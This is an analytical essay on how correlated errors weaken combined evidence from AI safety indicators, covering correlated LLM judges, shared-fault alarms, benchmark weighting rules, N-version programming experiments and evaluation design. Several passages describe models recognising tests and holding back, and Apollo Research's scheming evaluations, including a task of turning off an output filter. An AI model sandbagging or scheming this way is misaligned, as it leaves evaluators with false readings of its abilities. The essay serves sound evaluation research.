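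More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Although they came from three different companies, together they gave only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Ignoring this dependence can change a study's conclusion. On one subject, a test that treated every vote by a ten-judge panel as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that allowed for shared errors.

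Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors correlated at 0.39, and the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges like these could raise that number only to about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Some of these items are ambiguous, which could make the judges look wrong together, but in Kohli's simulations, differences in difficulty between items accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall.

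The effective number does not measure accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel had an effective number of 3.8 judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Average correlation can also miss a fault concentrated in a subgroup of judges. In their experiments, when such a subgroup failed together, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

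Neither 0.21 nor 0.56 applies directly to benchmarks and trend estimates, which are not judges. But the results make it hard to defend assuming that r is close to zero merely because the indicators come from different companies.

### Six alarms and a hidden fault

Many safety indicators give a yes-or-no result, such as whether a model passed a danger threshold. Suppose six indicators each fire with probability 0.6 if there is danger and 0.2 if there is not. One alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the indicators are independent, six alarms multiply the odds by 3⁶ = 729. An observer who initially put the probability of danger at 5% would raise it to 97.5%.

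Now add a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes all six fire whether or not there is danger, such as leaked answers to every test. All six fire if the fault is present, or if it is absent and each fires for its own reasons. The odds are therefore multiplied by

[0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6⁶] / [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁶] = 0.142 / 0.100 ≈ 1.4

The same observer would end with a probability of just under 7%. A single alarm multiplies the odds by 0.64/0.28 = 2.3, so one alarm is stronger evidence than six.

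| Indicators, all firing | Multiplier if independent | With a 1% chance of a fault | With a 10% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 81 | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 729 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

The evidence weakens because these indicators are so unreliable that even a real danger would set off all six less than 5% of the time, whereas a fault always sets off all six. Six alarms therefore raise the probability of a fault from 10% to about 98% for this observer.

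In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed the same effect in police line-ups. Using data from an experiment, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect were initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses could establish guilt with 95% certainty. If only one line-up in 10,000 were biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt would still peak at five unanimous witnesses, and ten would be weaker evidence than three.

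They also give the precedent of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin, a high court, voted to convict. A dissenting vote was a sign that the proceedings had not been hopelessly one-sided. In the six-alarm example, one silent indicator would rule out the fault, and five alarms out of six would multiply the odds by 121.5.

That last figure holds only if the fault always sets off every indicator. If the fault instead sets off each one 90% of the time, five alarms and one silence multiply the odds by only 5.5. More reliable indicators also weaken the paradox. If each fires 95% of the time when there is danger, six alarms multiply the odds by 7.6 and one alarm by 3.4, even with a 10% chance of the original fault. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test still carries some information, confidence falls at first and then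 rises again as results accumulate.

A shared fault, such as a tight token limit, could also silence every indicator. In this example, silence from six independent indicators would divide the odds of danger by 64. With a 10% chance of a fault that silences all six, their silence divides the odds by only 3.2. Anyone who discounts unanimous alarms because the indicators may share a fault should also discount unanimous silence.

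### Giving similar tests less weight

Some researchers try to correct for overlap by giving similar tests less weight. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) examined 12 benchmarks of how well models understand physical space and found two pairs that ranked models almost identically. Merging each pair into one score moved 22 of 51 models by three or more places in the rankings. But some of the overlap was shared signal about general ability. Removing the part of each score that general ability predicted cut the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.25.

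Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, argue that a fair rule should give every test some weight and similar tests similar weights. Small changes in a test should have small effects, and adding a near-copy of a test should barely affect tests that are very different from it. If an average contains one biology test and two nearly identical coding tests, equal weights would give coding two thirds of the total, whereas a clone-robust rule gives biology about half and each coding test about a quarter.

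These conditions have awkward consequences. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the approach and proves that, under any rule of the kind it studies, removing one item can sometimes lower the weight of another. The larger difficulty is deciding which tests are similar, since Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the user to choose how to measure the distance between them.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured distance by comparing written descriptions of the tests. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, and benchmark i received the weight

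wᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

before rescaling. Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between two descriptions, and h sets how close they must be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so a test with no neighbours has a weight of 1, and five tests with identical descriptions have one fifth each.

They applied the rule to 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. When they added four exact copies of a benchmark, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. The rule limited the effect of duplication, although the worst-affected model still moved 44 places. It did not clearly improve prediction. In the stricter of two comparisons, its ranking had a correlation of 0.839 with results on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.840 for equal weights. Using all eligible benchmarks instead of a selection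 of ten raised the correlation by about 0.035 with either method.

The advantage of the new weights over equal ones reversed when models reported different tests. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on the copies, the average movement was 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal ones. The new weights split the benchmark's weight equally among the original and its four copies, so the benchmark lost most of its influence for a model with only the original score. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating separate weights for each model from the tests it had reported, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

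None of these rules can remove an error that affects every test equally. For any weights that add up to 1,

Σwᵢ(T + B + eᵢ) = T + B + Σwᵢeᵢ

The weights affect only the last term. Kohli found much the same in practice. Established methods for combining the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when those methods could use the correct answers.

Weighting the tests can help if the shared error affects some more than others and the analyst knows by how much. Suppose one reading is T + B, the true value plus the whole shared error, and another is T + B/2. Doubling the second and subtracting the first gives T. But this multiplies the variance of the individual error by five, and some of the shared error remains if the second reading does not contain exactly half of B.

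Test descriptions don't show whether tests share a token limit. A maths test and a coding test have very different descriptions, which stay the same whether the evaluator allows 1 million tokens or 50 million. In a related check on BIG-Bench tasks, Lin and Lin removed the effect of general ability and found that the similarity of two tasks' descriptions had almost no relationship with the correlation between their remaining scores (estimate 0.014, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

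Description weights may discount the wrong evidence. Artificial Analysis runs 13 of the benchmarks in Lin and Lin's collection with its own software, so its results need not contain the same errors as the developers' results and could reveal a developer's mistake. A rule that considers only subject matter treats them much like copies because both sets of results cover the same subject. In Lin and Lin's simulation, exact copies of a score left the error unchanged, but four independent measurements of one ability out of eight reduced the average squared error by 10%.

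Weights calculated from the covariance of scores are hard to estimate from incomplete data, and they can penalise benchmarks that agree because they measure the same real ability. On 14 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, these weights predicted an unseen benchmark's ranking with an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for a simple average.

### Estimating the error correlation

To estimate r, an evaluator can change one assumption at a time and see how many indicators move together. Suppose five tests all use the same token budget, scaffold and grading method. The evaluator reruns all five with a larger budget, then restores the budget and changes the scaffold, then does the same for grading. If a change moves all five scores by a similar amount, that suggests a shared error, while a change that moves only one score suggests an error specific to that test.

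Say the common shifts are 8 points for the budget, 4 for the scaffold and 3 for grading, and the variance of each test's individual error is 60. If each shift is a fair guess at the standard deviation of that part of the shared error, and the three parts are independent, then

σ²(B) = 8² + 4² + 3² = 89

and r = 89/(89 + 60) = 0.60. The five tests are worth 1.5 independent ones, and their average has a standard error of about 10 points. Adding ten more tests with the same setup would reduce it only to 9.6. Correcting the token budget would reduce it to 6.1, because the shared variance would fall from 89 to 25. The exercise is therefore useful even if r itself remains rough, since it identifies which assumption to fix first.

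The method finds only errors from assumptions that someone thinks to vary, so it is more likely to underestimate r than overestimate it. Hossain and colleagues found that obvious differences between judges explained little. On their main dataset, judges with the same prompt style had errors no more strongly correlated than judges with different styles. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had errors that correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second increased the effective number by only 0.11.

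Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. For tests of AI ability, the nearest equivalent may be a later, more thorough test of the same model. For example, AISI's runs with 50 million tokens can serve as a reference for its earlier runs with 2.5 million, though the two tests may still share other errors.

Where no reference exists, analysts have to judge the correlation themselves. In experiments described in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), people's direct estimates of correlations varied less than estimates derived from other kinds of questions. Training and experience with the subject helped somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could also help. The estimate matters because *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* finds that the combined forecast is quite sensitive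 to dependence between the sources. A range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the correlation r is between 0.2 and 0.6, ten indicators are worth between 3.6 and 1.6 independent ones. Even this wide range rules out counting them as ten.

### The cost of discounting too much

Heavy discounting can delay the response to a real danger. In the example of the six alarms, suppose that an unnecessary precaution does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real danger does 10. Precautions are then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1/11, or 9.1%. If the observer starts with a 5% probability of danger and assumes a 10% chance of a shared fault, six alarms raise the probability of danger only to 7%, so the observer does nothing. If the chance of a fault is really 1%, the correct probability is 23% and the observer has made a serious mistake. Few people could say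 with confidence whether the chance of an unknown fault is 1% or 10%.

Delay also matters more when AI improves quickly. METR estimates that models' time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would become about 3.2 times as long while an observer waited six months for independent confirmation.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the link between weak detection and delay. They do not consider correlated errors, so their work supports this worry only indirectly. In their model, tests look for increasing levels of danger, and the estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k for each unit of severity, and the true level is a distance d above a threshold, the chance that they have detected the crossing is

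1 − e^(−kd)

A 90% chance of detection requires d = 2.3/k. If an analyst discounts positive results enough to effectively halve k, the danger must rise twice as far above the threshold for the analyst to have the same chance of recognising it.

Discounting agreement can mean worrying more. A smaller effective number of indicators makes their average more uncertain, but is no reason to lower it. Suppose ten indicators average 50, the danger threshold is 60 and each indicator's error has a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst has no other information, the chance that the true level is above 60 is about 1 in 1,300. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 11, so an analyst who wrongly assumed independence would greatly underestimate the danger. If the likely shared error is a tight token limit, which makes readings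 too low, the analyst should also raise the estimate.

Unanimous alarms are a reason to check immediately for a shared fault and to take easy precautions in the meantime. If evaluators in the six-alarm example rule out the fault, the multiplier returns from 1.4 to 729 and the probability of danger rises from 7% to 97.5%. If they find the fault, the alarms provide no evidence and the probability goes back to 5%.

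## Using different methods to avoid shared errors

An extra indicator helps little if it can fail for the same reason as the others. The eight cases show what people did instead to find a shared error, or what they could still do.

| Case | Shared assumption | Direction of the error | What exposed it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Six topics give six separate checks | Agreement looks stronger than it is | A calculation on the existing scores |
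| Token limits and scaffolds | The usual setup shows what a model can do | Too low, often most for strong models | Reruns with larger budgets or other scaffolds |
| SWE-bench and its replacements | The tests are fair and the answers unseen | Both ways | Engineers' reviews and searches for memorized answers |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Only a perfect answer counts | Too low, then a sudden jump | Partial credit for the same answers |
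| Automatic grading | Checkable work represents all work | Too high for messy work | People's reviews of code that had passed |
| Test recognition | Models act in tests as they do in use | Risk looks too low | A replay of a real incident, in part |
| Developers' own evidence | Disclosures are complete and accurate | Speed-ups too high, unreleased ability too low | METR's access inside Anthropic, in part |
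| Compute estimates | One database's assumptions hold | Levels either way, recent growth perhaps too low | Company accounts, chip sales or metered electricity |

In five of the eight cases, someone exposed at least part of the error by changing the shared assumption: the token budget, the scoring rule, the access to the company or, in two cases, who did the grading. A calculation on existing scores revealed the leaderboard's overlap. For test recognition and compute, the checks so far have not settled the main question. Adding another indicator of the same kind exposed none of the errors. SWE-Bench Pro was a new benchmark with harder tasks, but its builders again took the tests from projects' histories, and many were again unfair. Another leaderboard might not have helped either, since *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reports few independent signals in all three leaderboard families it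 examined.

The eight cases in the table are known because somebody questioned an assumption, so they are not a random sample. The table cannot include errors that nobody has looked for.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have directly tested whether working separately prevents shared errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The very high reliability claimed for this method depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption.

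Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, which meant checking 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used different cases for each program so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million more cases, compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, and counted any difference as a failure.

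The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were simple misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university cannot explain them. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made mistakes that others had made.

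The published counts imply that voting still helped. Averaged over all possible groups of three programs, a majority vote would fail on about 37 cases in a million, a rate 19 times lower than the average single program's. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

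### The critics

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it used a casual development process, classroom programmers, a small task and too little testing before acceptance. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams had produced only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

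In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The Los Angeles team had not published a test of whether that happened. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then analysed 20 programs from four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that group also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

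The objection about scale is harder to dismiss because the programs had at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them,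 and it appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a much smaller improvement than in 1986.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work is not enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. For any single input, two programs written separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

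P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never met.

The same formula applies to tests for danger. Suppose that 90% of dangers are of a common kind, which each test misses 10% of the time, and 10% are of an unusual kind, which each test misses 90% of the time. Each test then misses 18% of dangers overall. Two such tests both miss 9% of dangers, rather than the 3.2% expected if they failed independently, because half of the dangers that the first test misses are of the unusual kind, and the second test misses 90% of those too.

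In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, five versions of a program would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion if they failed independently, but their model requires 17. Adding versions can also make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a single program fails on it 60% of the time, a vote of three fails 65% of the time, and a very large vote almost always fails.

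*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two AI models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their average accuracy predicts, even if nothing else connects them. Whether models agree "too much" therefore depends on how the analyst accounts for difficulty. But when several indicators miss the same danger, the harm to the person relying on them is the same whether the danger was hard to detect or the indicators use the same software.

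### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Methods A and B now have their own difficulty functions, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which is impossible in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

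The next table pairs the test from the earlier example with three possible second tests.

| Second test | Misses common dangers | Misses unusual dangers | Both tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Different method, equally good overall | 20% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Different method, much weaker | 70% | 50% | 10.8% |

The second row shows the benefit that Littlewood and Miller describe. The third shows why Littlewood and colleagues warn that a different method can be so much weaker that a second copy of the good one would have been better. They also think nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. A smaller positive covariance is a more realistic hope.

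Using different methods reduces shared errors only if the methods find different cases hard. Ron and colleagues kept finding the same geometric mistake when they varied the company, the model and the programming language. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers later became known. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The three companies' models probably learned from much of the same text, so asking all three is closer to repeating one method than to using three.

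When failures are rare, experiments can seldom prove that two methods fail independently. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, because the tests would have to run for far too long. AI evaluators have even fewer severe events to learn from, so they have to argue from how each indicator works, which requires a list of what each one assumes.

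### A grid of indicators and assumptions

Such a list can be a grid with a row for each indicator and a column for each assumption. An X means the indicator would mislead if the assumption failed. In this invented example, an organisation watches six indicators.

| Indicator | Automatic grader is right | Token budget is enough | Scaffold is adequate | Public data are clean | Developer is candid | Model cooperates |
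|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | X | X | X | X | | X |
| Hacking test | X | X | X | | | X |
| Biology exam | X | | | X | | X |
| Sabotage test, read by people | | X | X | | | X |
| Staff survey on AI speed-up | | | | | X | |
| Count of disclosed incidents | | | | | X | |
| Indicators affected | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

"Model cooperates" means that the model tries as hard and behaves the same way in tests as it would in ordinary use. If this assumption failed, four of the six indicators would become unreliable, the most of any column. A model that recognized tests and held back would look weaker at coding, hacking and biology and, at the same time, better behaved on the sabotage test.

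The columns correspond to the overlapping groups of components that Shorthill and colleagues use for reactor software. When they adapted a hardware checklist for such software, they replaced the item on physical separation with one on how similar the components' inputs are. Similarly, running two AI tests in different buildings, or even at different organisations, does little to prevent shared errors if the tasks and settings are the same.

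A smaller column may be worth fixing first. Suppose the organisation thinks there is a 50% chance that its token budget is too small and a 5% chance that the model is holding back. On average, the budget problem would then affect 1.5 indicators and holding back would affect 0.2. A larger budget is also easier to arrange. Holding back may still deserve attention because it would do more harm if it happened.

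An indicator that avoids a shared assumption is a useful check only on other indicators of the same thing. The staff survey does not depend on the model's cooperation, but it cannot show whether the model can hack. The organisation has one direct test of hacking, which depends on four of the shared assumptions. A second hacking benchmark from another supplier would probably depend on the same four. Fine-tuning the model on hacking tasks would weaken the dependence on cooperation, and records of real attacks would remove it.

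The grid also depends on the person who fills it in, since a blank cell may mean only that nobody has thought of the connection. Ron and colleagues' programs differed in every column that the researchers had planned, but they shared a mistake about circles that no column covered. It helps to show the grid to someone who did not build the indicators and ask which columns are missing.

### What each method removes

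Seven kinds of evidence could fill some of the gaps. Each removes at least one assumption and keeps or introduces others.

| Method | Assumption removed | Assumption kept or introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Human-graded work | A program can judge the quality of the work | Graders are competent and consistent |
| Randomized trials | High scores mean useful help | Participants and tasks are typical |
| Field data | Test tasks resemble real ones | Someone records the results and shares them |
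| Incident reports | Evaluators have thought of the right danger | Someone notices the incident and discloses it |
| Private tests | Models have not seen the answers | The hidden tasks are sound |
| Budget sweeps | The usual token budget is enough | The scaffold, the grader and the model's cooperation |
| Outside inspection | The developer's account is complete | Inspectors are independent and free to publish |

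Budget sweeps are the easiest method to start with, because the evaluator keeps the same tasks and changes one setting. This also shows which assumption caused any change in the score. But budget sweeps remove only one column of the grid, and even a large budget may not be enough. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on computer networks, 40 times the limit in its narrower tests, and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

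Human grading is the best remedy when good work cannot be identified automatically. In METR's 2025 comparison, human graders found unusable code that had passed the automatic tests. However, graders may be unable to judge work more advanced than their own. Randomized trials avoid this problem by measuring what people accomplish with AI, but they have other faults. METR's follow-up trial, for example, was unreliable because participants withheld tasks.

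Of the seven, only field data and incident reports come from models in ordinary use, so they depend least on models behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. They are also the hardest to interpret. A rise in incidents may come from worse behaviour, more users or better detection, and a serious danger may not appear in the records until it has caused a disaster. They therefore work better as a check on other indicators than as the main warning.

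Private tests and outside inspection both replace one kind of trust with another. Keeping tasks secret helps prevent the answers from leaking but also hides faulty tests from outsiders. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting a second organisation examine the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Inspectors such as METR's team at Anthropic can see evidence that nobody could collect from outside the company, but they cannot always publish it.

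### A different measure can be the wrong one

An indicator can avoid every shared error and still be useless. A random number generator, for example, shares no errors with a set of benchmarks, but its output contains no information about AI. In the model of true level and shared error, the extra indicator z = T + u helps only because it contains the true level, T.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes how hard this is to achieve. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. To get early warning of scheming, it built tests in May 2024 of two abilities that scheming seemed to require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In one task, the model had to notice that a filter was blocking a word in its own output and turn the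 filter off. In December 2024 it published tests that measured scheming more directly, and it later compared the two sets across 22 models, running each test 100 times per model.

The early tests predicted the later ones poorly. The easy versions, which gave models plenty of hints, were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading. Many models scored zero on the hard early tests, and some of them could still have done well on the later ones. Apollo Research looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as an alarm, meaning that no model below the first threshold on the early tests exceeded the second on the later ones. The pairs that worked were often trivial, and Apollo Research considered the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

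The early tests were only weakly linked to the later ones, partly because of a design flaw. The hard early tasks often depended on a single odd insight, such as suspecting that something was altering the model's output, and even very capable models missed it. The later tests may also have contributed, because they measured a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do. Scores on the early tests correlated at 0.82 with general capability, while scores on the later ones correlated at only 0.41. So the weak link does not prove that the early tests measured nothing of value.

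Apollo Research calls this a small piece of evidence and advises evaluators to measure the dangerous ability itself wherever they can. That advice limits how different the tests should be. A hacking test with human graders and a larger budget still measures hacking. A test of some ability that hackers are thought to need shares fewer errors with the existing tests, but it may also provide weaker evidence about hacking. Before relying on a new kind of indicator, evaluators can check its past readings against later, more direct evidence, as Apollo Research did.

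### Costs

The most obvious drawback of using different methods is the expense. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Randomized trials need a lot of people's time, which often costs more than tokens.

Expensive methods also tend to use small samples, which makes them noisy. They are worth their cost when the suspected shared error is larger than the noise. METR's comparison of automatic and human grading, for example, covered 18 tasks. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 for an automatic benchmark of 500 tasks. If the benchmark's grader inflates scores by 15 points, its typical error is about 15 points and the small human-graded test is more accurate, but if the inflation is only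 5 points, the benchmark is more accurate.

Delays in getting results matter more in a field that moves this quickly. At METR's estimated doubling rate, the time horizons of the best models would have grown by about 60% during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

Changing the method also breaks the trend line, because scores from the new setup cannot be compared with old ones. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly for this reason. The usual solution is to run both methods on the same few models, which continues the old series and shows how far off it is.

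Keeping evaluators apart can also introduce errors. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because the teams would have had to talk less to the engineers who understood the whole system. Those conversations were an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, an AI evaluator who avoids all contact with the developer may use the wrong settings for a model. It seems better to share facts about the model freely but choose tasks, graders and methods separately.

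### A few excellent indicators or many varied ones

With a fixed budget, using more varied indicators leaves less money for each. The argument for using a few excellent ones is that higher quality prevents many errors. An evaluator with only two tests can give each a large token budget and suitable scaffolds, review every task carefully, and understand why a score changed. A long list of cheap tests produces more false alarms and lets people pick whichever result suits them.

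Suppose one excellent indicator has a typical error of 6 points and six cheaper ones each have a typical error of 15. The average of the six has a typical error of about 6.1 points if their errors are independent, and 8.7 points if the errors correlate at just 0.2. The excellent indicator is more accurate in both cases if its error really is 6 points, but this arithmetic can't establish that.

SWE-bench Verified is a reason to doubt such estimates. It was meant to be one excellent indicator, but it still contained unfair tests and leaked answers after the developers' review. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against this sort of disappointment. In their hypothetical example, adding a second version of a program only halves the average probability of failure, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the upper limit that an assessor can put on the probability of failure with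 99% confidence might fall tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, because the second version helps most when the first is unusually bad. People who watch for severe dangers care more about that bad case than about the average.

The stronger argument is therefore for using a few good indicators that rest on different assumptions. For hacking, these might be a test with a very large token budget, a test of a version of the model fine-tuned to draw out its full ability, and a record of real attacks. No assumption in the grid should be marked for all three. Cheap benchmarks can still track the trend, as long as nobody counts each one as separate confirmation.

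If any single alarm is enough to trigger action, Littlewood and Miller's theory also suggests how to divide a larger set of tests. With five tests and three equally good methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This result does not extend to a rule that requires two alarms out of three, where three different methods can do worse than three tests that use the same method, even if every test is equally reliable by itself.
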